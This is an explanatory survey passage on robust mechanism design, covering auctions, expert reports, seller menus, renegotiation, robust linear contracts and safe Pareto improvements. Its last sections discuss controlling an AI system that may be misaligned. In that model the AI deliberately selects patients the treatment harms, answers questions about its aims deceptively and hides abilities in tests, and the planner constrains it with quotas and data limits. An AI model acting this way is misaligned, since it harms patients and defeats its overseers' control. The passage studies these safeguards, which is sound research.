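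Even when the curves match, the agents must agree about which outcome belongs on which side. *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows this with an auction of a painting that is worth a + bt to Ann and s + bt to Bob and must go to one of them. The only curve that fits both bidders' incentives is again a + s + bt = K. Above it, Ann's value exceeds her price, so she should win, but Bob's value exceeds his price too. A rule can therefore only give the painting to the same person every time. Jehiel and colleagues later found that, for beliefs close to an estimate, local robustness still requires the curves to match, but the agents no longer have to agree about the sides.

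A second-price auction can nevertheless work reasonably well here. If all four numbers are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it has an equilibrium in which the winner depends on what both bidders know. A bidder does not regret her bid after learning the rival's bid, but she may regret it after learning the rival's s and t, so the equilibrium violates the ex post condition.

The theorem does not apply in some important settings. With one-dimensional information and single crossing, even efficient rules can be ex post incentive compatible. With private values, Bob's information does not affect how Ann trades a against b, so her curves keep the same shape. Bikhchandani showed in 2006 that the theorem also does not apply to auctions where the seller may keep the object and bidders don't care who else gets it. For example, the seller can ask Bob for t, offer Ann the painting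 at a price of 1, and keep it if she declines. Ann buys when a + bt is above 1, so the outcome depends on both people's information. Bob has no reason to lie because he never gets the painting.

### Settling for nearly the best outcome

Oddly, a term too small for anyone to notice can eliminate every useful rule. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris (2011), in *The robustness of robust implementation*, argue that ex post implementation has this discontinuity but robust implementation does not. They let the outcome vary with agents' beliefs and require only that every rationalizable message lead to a nearly optimal outcome.

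In one example, a painting is worth a private amount to each bidder plus a shared amount of at most 0.1 that depends on both bidders' information. The seller ignores the shared part and runs a second-price auction. If Ann's private amount is 0.80 and Bob's is 0.75, she has no reason to bid outside the range from 0.80 to 0.90, and he has no reason to bid outside the range from 0.75 to 0.85. Bob may win, depending on what each believes, but the painting is worth only 0.05 less to him than to Ann. In general, the wrong bidder can win only if the private amounts differ by at most 0.1, so the auction can lose at most 0.1 in value.

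The same reasoning applies to the park with a weight of 0.25. Suppose the council is wrong by at most 0.05 about what a unit of the park is worth to any resident. Ann's best reply differs by at most 0.05 from what it would be if the council's model were right. If nobody's report is off by more than D, the next round of deletion leaves reports that are off by at most 0.5D + 0.05. Repeating this brings the bound down to 0.1. At worst, three residents with type 0.5 all report 0.6, and the council builds a park of size 2.7 when 2.4 would be best. This wastes 1.6 per cent of the possible surplus. If the residents predict one another's reports correctly, nothing is wasted, because their misreports exactly offset the council's error.

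The tolerance shrinks as interdependence grows. With a weight of 0.45, the contraction property still holds, but the same error of 0.05 allows reports that are off by 0.5, half the range of possible types.

The general theorem assumes a one-dimensional model that satisfies the contraction property and a form of single crossing, and a direct mechanism in which any lie makes an agent worse off when the others are honest. For any extra loss the planner is willing to accept, the same mechanism stays within that limit if the true payoffs are close enough to the model's, whatever agents believe. The planner needn't know the true payoffs. Some agents' payoffs may even be completely different, provided that it is common p-belief among the other agents, for p close to one, that they are not dealing with such people.

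Without a starting model of this kind, the planner may achieve nothing. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob each have two payoff types. The bridge is worth 2 to Ann if both have their first type or both have their second, and −2 otherwise. Bob loses 1 when Ann gains and gains 1 when she loses. Which of Ann's types values the bridge more depends entirely on her beliefs about Bob's type, so no mechanism can reliably tell her types apart. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris prove that for any mechanism, some fixed probability of building does at least as well for the council at every profile of payoff types as the mechanism does there under the worst beliefs. In the auction, by contrast, a bidder with a private amount of 1 always values the painting more than one with a private amount of 0.

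### Experts who may be biased

So far, agents have had their information for free. In *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2023), they must incur a cost to learn the state, and their payoffs may, with small probability, be completely different from those in the planner's model. In the paper's example, a chief executive wants to sign a contract if it is sound and reject it if it is flawed. She hires two experts, here called Ann and Bob, and never finds out whether their reports were right, so their bonuses can depend only on what they report.

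Suppose a review costs an expert 1 and the contract is sound with probability 0.4. Normal experts care only about their bonus minus the cost of the review. With a small probability η, at least one expert is not normal and may have a large stake in the decision or be unable to review the contract. The experts may hold any beliefs about each other that come from a common prior, but their messages matter to them only through the resulting decisions and bonuses. The executive wants a mechanism with some equilibrium that gives the right decision with high probability, for both sound and flawed contracts, whenever η is small enough.

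An obvious scheme pays both experts if their reports agree. If they disagree, it pays nothing and decides the contract by a coin toss. Its weakness is similar to that of the email game. Suppose nature draws a number 0, 1, 2 and so on, where 0 has probability 0.01 and each later number is 1 per cent less likely than the one before. Ann has a huge stake in rejection if the number is 0, and otherwise everyone has normal payoffs. Ann learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains the number, while Bob learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on contains it.

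When the number is 0, Ann reports "flawed" without reviewing the contract. When Bob learns that the number is 0 or 1, he thinks 0 slightly more likely, so Ann will probably report "flawed" whatever the contract is like. He does the same and saves the cost of a review. When Ann learns that the number is 1 or 2, she thinks 1 more likely, so she also reports "flawed" without a review. The same reasoning applies at every higher number. Nobody reviews the contract, and the executive always rejects it, although both experts are normal 99 per cent of the time.

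Unequal bonuses prevent this. The executive signs only if both experts report "sound". She pays each of them 8 if both do so, 2 if both report "flawed", and nothing if they disagree. Reviewing the contract is now worthwhile for an expert who thinks the other is honest with probability above 0.45 and otherwise always reports "flawed". Bob therefore reviews it when he learns that the number is 0 or 1. In any such chain, Bob gives up at 1 only if 1 is at least 18 per cent less likely than 0, Ann follows at 2 only if 2 is at least 18 per cent less likely than 1, and so on. The numbers at which someone gives up therefore have a total probability of at most 5.5 times that of 0.

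If Ann has a stake in signing, she does no harm as long as she can review the contract at a cost of 1. Bob's honest report of "flawed" blocks a bad contract, so she would only lose her bonus by contradicting him. But if she cannot review the contract, she always reports "sound", because that at least gets sound contracts signed. Bob then follows her to earn the bonus of 8, so both experts report "sound" at every number.

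### Why a confession helps

Pei and Strulovici solve this by adding a third message, which amounts to confessing "I want it signed". The mechanism, with adjusted bonuses, is as follows. Each cell gives the decision and each expert's bonus.

| | Bob: "flawed" | Bob: "sound" | Bob: "I want it signed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: "flawed" | reject, 16 | reject, 0 | reject, 15 |
| Ann: "sound" | reject, 0 | sign, 22 | sign, 0 |
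| Ann: "I want it signed" | reject, 15 | sign, 0 | sign, 15 |

For Ann, confessing leads to the same decision as reporting "sound", whatever Bob does. Suppose Ann cannot review the contract and Bob never calls a flawed contract sound. If Ann always reports "sound", she earns 22 with probability at most 0.4, or at most 8.8 on average. If she confesses, she earns 15 with probability at least 0.6, or at least 9 on average, so she confesses.

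When there was only one message for a sound contract, both biased and well-informed experts had to use it. That message carried the highest bonus, so other experts then had a reason to copy the biased ones. Confessing pays less than agreeing on either real report, so a normal expert who thinks the other is honest with probability at least one half still prefers to do the review.

With n states, each expert has 2n − 1 messages. One stands for the most likely state, whose outcome is the default when the experts disagree. Each other state has two messages, a confident report and a confession. The proof starts with a restricted game in which experts cannot confidently report a false state. In this game, honesty is an expert's best choice even if they think the other is honest with probability slightly below one half. A lemma of Kajii and Morris then implies that a nearly honest equilibrium exists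 when abnormal experts are rare enough. Finally, Pei and Strulovici show that no expert would want to send the forbidden reports if they were allowed.

Any rule can be implemented this way as long as one state is strictly more likely than each of the others, but the bonuses grow as its lead shrinks. In the example, the two experts must receive more than 24 in total on average for reviews that cost 2. If the contract were sound with probability 0.49, the figure would be 204. An executive who is sure that a review never costs more than 1 can do without confessions and pay a little over 7.

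### When payoff errors are common

The guarantee depends on abnormal experts being rare. Suppose the contract is sound but Ann has an enormous stake in rejection. The executive can sign it only if Bob has a message that gets it signed almost regardless of Ann's report. But if Bob has an enormous stake in signing, he can send the same message for a flawed contract. Pei and Strulovici prove that no finite mechanism can implement a non-constant rule, even approximately, for all such payoffs. They also show that for any finite mechanism there are circumstances, with abnormal experts no more common than η, in which every equilibrium gives the wrong outcome in some state with probability at least a fixed multiple of η. Only unlimited stakes have this effect, because an executive who knew an upper limit on the stakes and on the cost of a review could pay bonuses large enough to outweigh them.

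Bad equilibria also remain. If Bob's report doesn't depend on the contract, neither can Ann's bonus, so she has no reason to review the contract. Every finite mechanism therefore has an equilibrium in which experts who care only about money review nothing. For the same experts, any positive cost of review rules out continuous implementation in Oury and Tercieux's sense. The executive's guarantee instead uses Kajii and Morris's standard of closeness, which limits the prior probability that experts are abnormal.

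### A seller with the wrong demand model

Small payoff errors can hurt a planner even when there is only one agent, and so no beliefs about other agents. *Sellers with misspecified models* (Madarász and Prat, 2017) studies a seller who offers a menu of products and prices based on an approximate model of what buyers want.

Suppose a software firm sells a basic and a premium version, and extra copies cost nothing to make. In its model, half the customers are casual users who value either version at 40, and half are professionals who value the basic version at 60 and the premium version at 100. The most profitable menu charges 40 for basic and 80 for premium. Professionals gain 20 from either version, and the firm counts on them to choose premium, which would give it an average profit of 60 per customer.

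Now suppose casual users actually value the software at 39.90 and professionals value the premium version at 99.90. Casual users buy nothing. Professionals gain 20 from the basic version and 19.90 from the premium one, so they buy the basic version. Profit falls from 60 to 20, and it would fall by the same amount if the planner had overestimated each value by only a penny.

If the firm cuts both prices by 1, casual users come back, but professionals still prefer the basic version, and profit is 39. Madarász and Prat instead propose keeping the products and giving buyers a fixed share of the profit on each one. With a share of 5 per cent, the prices are 38 and 76. Professionals now gain 22 from the basic version and 23.90 from the premium version, so they choose premium, and profit is 57.

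The general argument is short. Let δ be the largest error in what any buyer thinks a product is worth, and σ the share of profit that the seller gives away. A buyer who switches from the intended product to another can gain at most 2δ from errors in the model. In switching to a product that earns the seller L less, the buyer gives up a discount of σL. Nobody therefore switches unless L is at most 2δ/σ. If M is the highest profit on any product, the seller falls short of the profit in the model by at most

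2δ/σ + σM.

With δ = 0.1, M = 80 and a share of 5 per cent, this is 8. If the error is a hundred times smaller and the share ten times smaller, it is 0.8. The seller needs to know roughly how wrong the model could be, but not in which direction.

Without the discount, the loss need not shrink as the model improves. It usually shrinks when buyers differ in only one respect, because a buyer who abandons the intended product tends to move to the next one down, which earns nearly as much. When tastes have several dimensions, the best menu often leaves some buyers indifferent between products that earn very different profits. Madarász and Prat prove that any scheme that starts from the model's best menu and adjusts only the prices must include some profit sharing for its loss to vanish as the model improves.

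The repair also helps sellers who choose to use a crude model. Madarász and Prat (2010), in *Screening with an Approximate Type Space*, consider sellers who could describe every buyer but find the best menu too hard to compute, and sellers who can afford to survey only a few typical customers. Sellers who survey fewer customers should offer larger discounts.

Mechanisms designed for the worst case rather than for one model can still have such problems. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) shows that many mechanisms with the best possible guarantee over a set of distributions lose that guarantee at distributions just outside the set, because they fit one extreme worst case too closely. The paper recommends adding all nearby distributions to the set before choosing the mechanism.

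## Uncertainty about how choices lead to outcomes

The software firm misjudged its customers, but it knew what each choice would bring. A buyer who chose the premium version got it at the listed price. Every planner so far has had this kind of knowledge. The planner writes the outcome function g, the agents send messages m, and g(m) is the end of the matter. In practice the planner often controls only a decision, and something else turns that decision into the result the planner cares about:

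messages m → decision g(m) → final result.

The planner still knows the first arrow, because g is the planner's own rule. Several literatures study planners who do not know the second.

| Setting | What the planner chooses | What happens next | What the planner does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation | A mechanism | Agents replace the decision with one they all prefer | Which one they will agree on |
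| Hidden technology | A pay contract | A worker chooses how to work | Which ways of working exist |
| Choice of game | A game with known payoffs | The players play it | How they will play |
| Delegated treatment | A quota and some patient data | An AI system picks the patients | What the data predict, and whether the AI shares the planner's aim |

### Folding the link into payoffs

Harsanyi's argument that all uncertainty about a game reduces to uncertainty about payoffs suggests a shortcut. Write h(a, θ) for the final result when the decision is a and the state is θ. An agent who knows the link h values the decision a at

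uᵢ(h(a, θ), θ),

which is an ordinary payoff function over decisions. We can treat the pair (θ, h) as the state and apply the usual incentive conditions. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, call this the translation principle. Maskin monotonicity, for example, becomes a condition on how agents rank the results h(a, θ) instead of the decisions a. Agents who are unsure about h average over their beliefs about it, and these beliefs become one more part of the belief hierarchy.

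The shortcut handles the agents' incentives, but the planner's goal f specifies final results, so the planner has to solve h(a, θ) = f(θ) for a to find the right decision, and the answer depends on h. Suppose Ann and Bob own quarries and care only about how much stone the council orders. The council wants to order a bridge if the contractor can finish it and a ferry if not. Ann and Bob know whether the contractor can finish, but their payoffs don't depend on it, so every mechanism gives them the same game with the same equilibria in both cases. A model that records only payoffs therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, although the council needs to. This conclusion is an inference from the definitions and Maskin's argument, not a published theorem.

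Even when agents care about how decisions lead to outcomes, including that link in their payoffs can leave a hard problem. Corchón and Triossi (2005), in *Implementation with State Dependent Feasible Sets and Preferences*, study decisions that may prove impossible to carry out. A "reversion function", known to the agents, turns each impossible decision into a possible one. If the planner could choose this function, the problem would be trivial, because the planner could always make the same impossible decision and have the function turn it into f(θ). Corchón and Triossi therefore take the function as given, and assume that somebody loses when a decision proves impossible. For taxes, the only methods that work put taxpayers in a fixed order and charge each the least that still lets those after them cover the rest. Suppose the council needs 100, Ann has 60 and Bob has 70. If Ann comes first,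 she pays 30 and Bob pays all 70.

### Agents who rewrite the decision

Many mechanisms rely on threats that nobody would want to carry out. In the bridge table, the council did nothing when the two reports differed, although both residents would have preferred either project. If Ann and Bob can replace that decision with one they both like better, the threat disappears. Maskin and Moore use h to describe this renegotiation. They assume that the agents can predict its result, that no other outcome would be better for everyone than that result, and that it leaves nobody worse off than the original decision would.

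Their simplest example, adapted to the council's decision, has three options. Ann always ranks a stone bridge first, a wooden bridge second and a ferry last. In heavy traffic, Bob ranks the wooden bridge first, the stone bridge second and the ferry last. In light traffic, he likes the ferry best. The council wants the stone bridge in heavy traffic and the ferry in light traffic, so it lets Bob choose between these two, which works if there is no renegotiation.

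Suppose Bob chooses the ferry in heavy traffic. Both residents prefer either bridge to the ferry, so they renegotiate. The council still gets what it wants if they always settle on the stone bridge. But if they always settle on the wooden bridge, Bob's favourite, he will choose the ferry in order to get it.

In that case no other mechanism works either. In heavy traffic, Bob could deviate by sending the messages he sends in light traffic. To keep him from gaining, the resulting combination of messages must lead to the stone bridge for certain, since the other decisions both end in the wooden bridge. But in light traffic, Ann could produce the same combination by sending her heavy-traffic messages. She would then get the stone bridge, or something she likes at least as much, instead of the ferry. So she deviates, and the council does not get its ferry.

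A similar argument limits what contracts can do. Suppose a seller can spend 3 to improve a good, raising its value to the buyer from 10 to 14. The good is worth nothing to the seller, and no court can verify the investment or the value. The parties might set a price of 13.90 and let the buyer refuse delivery, intending that he accept only an improved good. But he can refuse even the improved good and renegotiate. If they then split the gains evenly, he pays 7 for the improved good and 5 for the ordinary one. Investing raises the seller's price by 2 but costs her 3, so she does not invest.

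No contract can do better than a price gap of 2 between an improved good and an ordinary one, which is half of what the investment is worth. Suppose the buyer sends the messages he would send in equilibrium for an ordinary good, while the seller sends those she would send for an improved one. If the good is improved, the buyer can bring about this combination by deviating, so he must not pay less by doing so. If the good is ordinary, the seller can bring it about, so she must not earn more. The gap between the two equilibrium prices is therefore at most the difference between what this combination yields in the two cases. The contract prescribes the same thing in both, so the only difference comes from bargaining after a failed trade, which adds 7 if the good is improved and 5 if it is ordinary.

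Maskin and Moore link this negative result to the assumption that both parties are risk-neutral. If the parties are risk-averse, a contract can punish a deviation with a lottery. They can renegotiate its outcome, but only after they have borne the risk. Maskin and Moore disagree about how much renegotiation matters. Maskin has argued that fully rational parties should be able to bind themselves to the original contract, and Moore, writing with Hart, has disputed this.

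### When the planner does not know the bargain

The bound of 2 depends on an even split. If the buyer could instead make take-it-or-leave-it offers, he would get the good for free after any failed trade, whatever its quality, so the gap and the seller's reward would both be zero. A planner who does not know which side will have more bargaining power has to allow for this possibility.

Neeman and Pavlov (2013), in *Ex post renegotiation-proof mechanism design*, require an equilibrium to survive every plausible form of renegotiation. In one of their examples, a good is worth 1 to the seller and either 0 or 2 to the buyer, and both know which. The mechanism asks the buyer for his value. If he reports 2, he buys the good at a price p, and if he reports 0, there is no trade. Reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for any p between 0 and 2, but it survives renegotiation only if p is exactly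 1. At a price of 1.50, a buyer who values the good at 2 can report 0 and then offer the seller 1.20, which is more than the good is worth to her. At a price of 0.50, a buyer who values the good at 0 can report 2, buy it and sell it back for 0.90.

At a price of 1, the seller's payoff is the same whatever the buyer reports, so the buyer cannot use a false report to weaken her position before bargaining. Neeman and Pavlov show more generally that when two agents know each other's payoffs, each agent's payment must reflect the full effect of their report on the other agent, and the payments must add up to zero. In many settings no payments meet both conditions, and then the planner can't implement anything.

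A third agent removes the difficulty. The planner can ask two agents for the state and make both pay a large sum to the third if they disagree. The third agent has no reason to return the money, so renegotiation does not undo the threat, and every efficient rule becomes implementable. However, this is partial implementation, because two agents who tell the same lie also avoid the fine.

Amorós (2004), in *Nash implementation and uncertain renegotiation*, sets a stronger requirement, that a single mechanism produce the right results in every Nash equilibrium and for every admissible renegotiation function. This is impossible in the example with two bridges, because one of the ways Ann and Bob might renegotiate makes every mechanism fail. Amorós finds that much depends on whether the planner can sometimes take resources away from the agents. In the working paper of the same title, two rules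 for dividing goods meet the conditions for implementation only if the planner can throw goods away. One divides goods as a competitive market would, in a version adjusted for limited supplies, and the other selects efficient divisions in which nobody envies anyone else.

Residents who bargain over an inefficient division of 100 loaves will reach an efficient one. If the planner has destroyed 40 loaves, they can only divide the remaining 60, however well they bargain. But the threat to destroy bread works only if the planner is willing to carry it out and residents believe this.

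### A worker with unknown options

How a choice turns out can also depend on agents' hidden actions. Koch (2020), in *Implementation with Ex Post Hidden Actions*, studies cases where these actions change how much agents value a mechanism's outcomes, as can happen when firms bid to enter a market. Agents then do not always do best by reporting their values truthfully, even in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction.

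*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a planner who, unlike Koch's, may not know every choice available to the worker. The planner hires the worker and sees only the output y. Each method of working has a cost to the worker and a probability distribution over output. The planner knows some methods, and the worker may know others. A contract pays the worker w(y) ≥ 0, and the worker chooses the method with the highest expected pay minus cost. The planner judges a contract by its lowest expected profit over all sets of methods that include the known ones.

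Suppose the only method the planner knows of produces 100 and costs the worker 25. A planner who was sure no other method existed would pay a little over 25 for an output of 100 and keep nearly 75. But the worker may also have an effortless method that has a 10 per cent chance of producing 100 and otherwise produces nothing. He would earn about 2.50 on average from this method, more than he would clear from the known one, so he would use it. The planner's average profit would then fall to about 7.50, and an effortless method with a much smaller chance of success would bring it close to zero.

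A share of output protects the planner better. If the worker gets a fraction α, the known method leaves him with 100α − 25. Whatever method he chooses must leave him with at least this much after costs, so his expected pay is at least 100α − 25. The planner receives (1 − α)/α for every unit the worker is paid, so expected profit is at least

((1 − α)/α) · (100α − 25) = 125 − 100α − 25/α.

The derivative, −100 + 25/α², is zero at α = 1/2. The planner therefore offers half the output and is sure of an expected profit of at least 25. In the worst case, the worker also has an effortless method that produces 50 on average. It leaves him with 25, the same as the known method, so he would switch to it if it produced even slightly more.

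Carroll proves that no contract of any shape has a better guarantee than the best linear one. For any reasonable contract w there are numbers κ and λ > 0 such that

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y)

for every output y, and the contract's guarantee is κ plus λ times what the worker can earn, net of cost, from the known methods. Now raise the pay at each output until the two sides are equal. The new contract is a straight line. Since pay has only gone up, the known methods leave the worker at least as well off, and the guarantee does not fall. Removing any fixed sum from the line then helps the planner without changing what the worker does.

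For example, suppose the planner pays a bonus of 50 for any output of 60 or more, and output can't exceed 100. An effortless method that produces 60 half the time, and otherwise nothing, is as good for the worker as the known method, and the planner gets 5 on average. Replacing the bonus with the line through (0, 0) and (60, 50) gives the worker five sixths of output. This never pays less than the bonus, yet it raises the planner's guarantee to 11.7. Reducing the worker's share to a half raises the guarantee to 25.

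The planner can do still better by choosing the share at random. Kambhampati (2022) proves in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that randomizing improves the guarantee whenever the best fixed contract gives the worker a positive share. Suppose the planner offers 40 per cent with probability 3/4 and 50 per cent with probability 1/4. An effortless method that produces 37.5 tempts a worker on 40 per cent, but a worker on 50 per cent stays with the known method, and the planner's profit averages 29.4. An effortless method must produce 50 to tempt both, and the planner's profit then averages 28.75. No other hidden methods reduce the average further, so the guarantee is 28.75 instead of 25.

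*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the contracts in such a lottery can all be linear and that the gain from randomising can be arbitrarily large. The gain exists only if the worker's methods do not depend on which contract is drawn, which seems reasonable if the factory determines the methods. A planner who fears that the worst-case methods will depend on the contract drawn gains nothing from the lottery and is back to 25.

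### Choosing a game without predicting play

In the models of renegotiation and hidden methods, the planner can predict what agents will do once they know their options. Often the planner cannot be sure even of this. In Chicken, two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. The game has two equilibria, each favouring a different player, and a third in which both players randomise. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium people will play, so the planner is uncertain about behaviour rather than payoffs.

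*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers a planner who must decide which game others will play. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the players would reach in game Γ. The planner does not know Π or assign probabilities to it, but makes two assumptions that link different games. First, removing a strictly dominated action does not change how people play. Second, people play two games in the same way if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one game into the other. A game Γ′ is a safe improvement on Γ if the planner likes Π(Γ′) at least as much as Π(Γ) for every Π that fits the assumptions. It is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every such Π, no player does worse in Γ′ than in Γ.

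Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example in which Bob has a third action, conceding, which gives Ann 8 and Bob 0 whatever Ann does. Bob always does better by swerving, so by the first assumption he never concedes, even though 8 is the largest total payoff the players can reach.

The players could agree to share the 8, but they may not agree on how. If Ann expects to dare while Bob swerves, and Bob expects the reverse, each expects a payoff of 5, and no division of 8 gives both of them 5. They can instead agree to play a "token game". Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit in advance to what they will then do. In the table, Ann's payoff comes first.

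| What they write | Payoffs if they simply played Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Ann "dare", Bob "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob concedes and Ann pays him 3 |
| Ann "swerve", Bob "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob concedes and Ann pays him 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob concedes and Ann pays him 4 |

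Every payoff v in Chicken has become 0.5v + 2.5. The token game has the same structure as Chicken without the third action, so by the second assumption Ann and Bob write down what they would otherwise have done. Once conceding is ruled out, every payoff in the original game is at most 5, so 0.5v + 2.5 is at least v. Both players can therefore accept the token game whatever they expect of each other, and a planner who cares about both should prefer it without predicting how they will play.

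The conclusion depends on the second assumption, which is plausible but may not hold. If the numbers are utilities, rescaling them does not change rational play, and each player dares with probability 1/6 in the mixed equilibrium of both games. If they are sums of money, people may take more care to avoid losing 9 than losing 2. Suppose both players would have swerved in Chicken but both write "dare" when the penalty is milder. Each then gets −2 instead of 3, so the improvement was not safe.

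Commitments also have to be credible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces safe Pareto improvements with the example of two countries that dispute a desert and each send a representative. The countries tell their representatives to leave their armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it meant war. The representatives then bargain as they would have with armies, but if both insist on the desert, no war follows. Each country must be sure, though, that the other's representative will treat a harmless clash as a disaster. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore considers promises that others can check afterwards, such as those behind a token game.

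A planner comparing many games also faces a computational problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is computationally hard in general, but that natural assumptions such as the two above allow an efficient procedure. They present safe improvement as a complement to judging a mechanism by its best or worst equilibrium.

### Data that may help or harm

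In the last case, the planner hands the choice over to an AI system. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a planner who decides which patients receive a treatment. The planner gains 1 from treating a patient who benefits, loses 1 from treating a patient who is harmed, and gets 0 from leaving a patient untreated. The planner knows what share of patients in each group would benefit. An AI system can use further data, such as scans or clinical notes, to select individual patients, but the planner doesn't know how these data relate to benefit. The planner also doesn't know whether the AI is aligned and maximises the planner's payoff, or is misaligned and minimises it.

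The planner has two instruments. One is a quota that fixes the share of patients the AI must treat, which the planner can check by counting, without having to understand any single decision. The other is a limit on how much the data can reveal.

Suppose 40 per cent of patients would benefit. Without the AI, the planner's best choice is to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. With a quota of 40 per cent and no limits on the data, the best case is that the data identify everyone who would benefit and the AI treats exactly those people, for +0.4. In the worst case, the data are just as informative but the AI treats only people whom the treatment harms, for −0.4. Without the quota, it could treat all 60 per cent who would be harmed, for −0.6.

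Fudenberg and Liang let the planner weigh the best case against the worst. With unlimited data, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst, so a planner who puts more weight on the worst case than on the best should not use the AI. Limits on the data change this trade-off. Suppose the planner supplies only data for which each patient's estimated chance of benefit must lie between 25 and 100 per cent, and sets the quota at 20 per cent. In the best case, the AI treats 20 per cent of patients, all of whom benefit, and the payoff is +0.2. In the worst case, it treats the same share, but only a quarter of them benefit, and the payoff is −0.1. A planner who puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst case gets a weighted payoff of −0.08 without the limit on data and +0.02 with it.

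The best limit on the data is one-sided. When most patients would not benefit, an aligned AI mainly needs to find the few who would, so the data may be conclusive about benefit. They should not be conclusive about harm, because that mostly helps a misaligned AI find victims. When most patients would benefit, the advice is reversed. Fudenberg and Liang also show that a planner should first hand over to the AI the groups whose success rate is closest to one half, where the planner's own information is least useful. In their example, a cautious planner relies on the AI first for patients aged 18 to 39 (success rate 4/9), then for those aged 40 to 75 (7/10), and last for the oldest (1/10).

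The planner in this model knows more than they seem to. They know that a set of scans never implies a chance of benefit below 25 per cent, which is knowledge about how scans predict benefit. If they are wrong about that, the worst case is worse than −0.1. The quota doesn't have this weakness, because an AI that may treat only 20 per cent of patients can't do worse than −0.2, even if the data turn out to be perfectly informative.

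### What each remedy asks of the planner

Ex post incentive compatibility secures the right decision whatever agents believe. But if the planner does not know how decisions lead to outcomes, honest reports help only if someone can report on that too. In renegotiation among three or more agents who all know the state, the agents can do so, and Neeman and Pavlov's fines give them an incentive to be honest.

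Asking is less useful in the other settings. In Carroll's model, Kambhampati and colleagues show that no menu of contracts improves on the best lottery over linear contracts, even though the worker knows every method available to him and his choice from a menu might reveal something about them. A misaligned AI that wants to do harm would answer any question about its aims as an aligned one would. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study an AI agent whose preferences, feasible actions and information are all unknown. Asking is more useful there because they assume that an agent can hide an ability in a test but cannot fake one.

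A planner who cannot ask how choices lead to outcomes can still rely on facts that hold whatever the link is. Carroll's planner needs to know one method that the worker can use, and Fudenberg and Liang's planner needs to know a success rate and be able to count treatments. Both give up some potential gain for this protection. Carroll's planner, who offers the worker half the output, keeps 50 when the worker uses the known method, whereas a confident planner would keep 75. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the limits on the AI lower the best case from 0.4 to 0.2.

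Comparing games requires less sacrifice, since nobody gives up anything in any outcome of the token game. But the comparison only ranks one game above another. A contract for half the output guarantees the planner an expected payoff of 25, while the token game can still leave Ann and Bob with −2 each.
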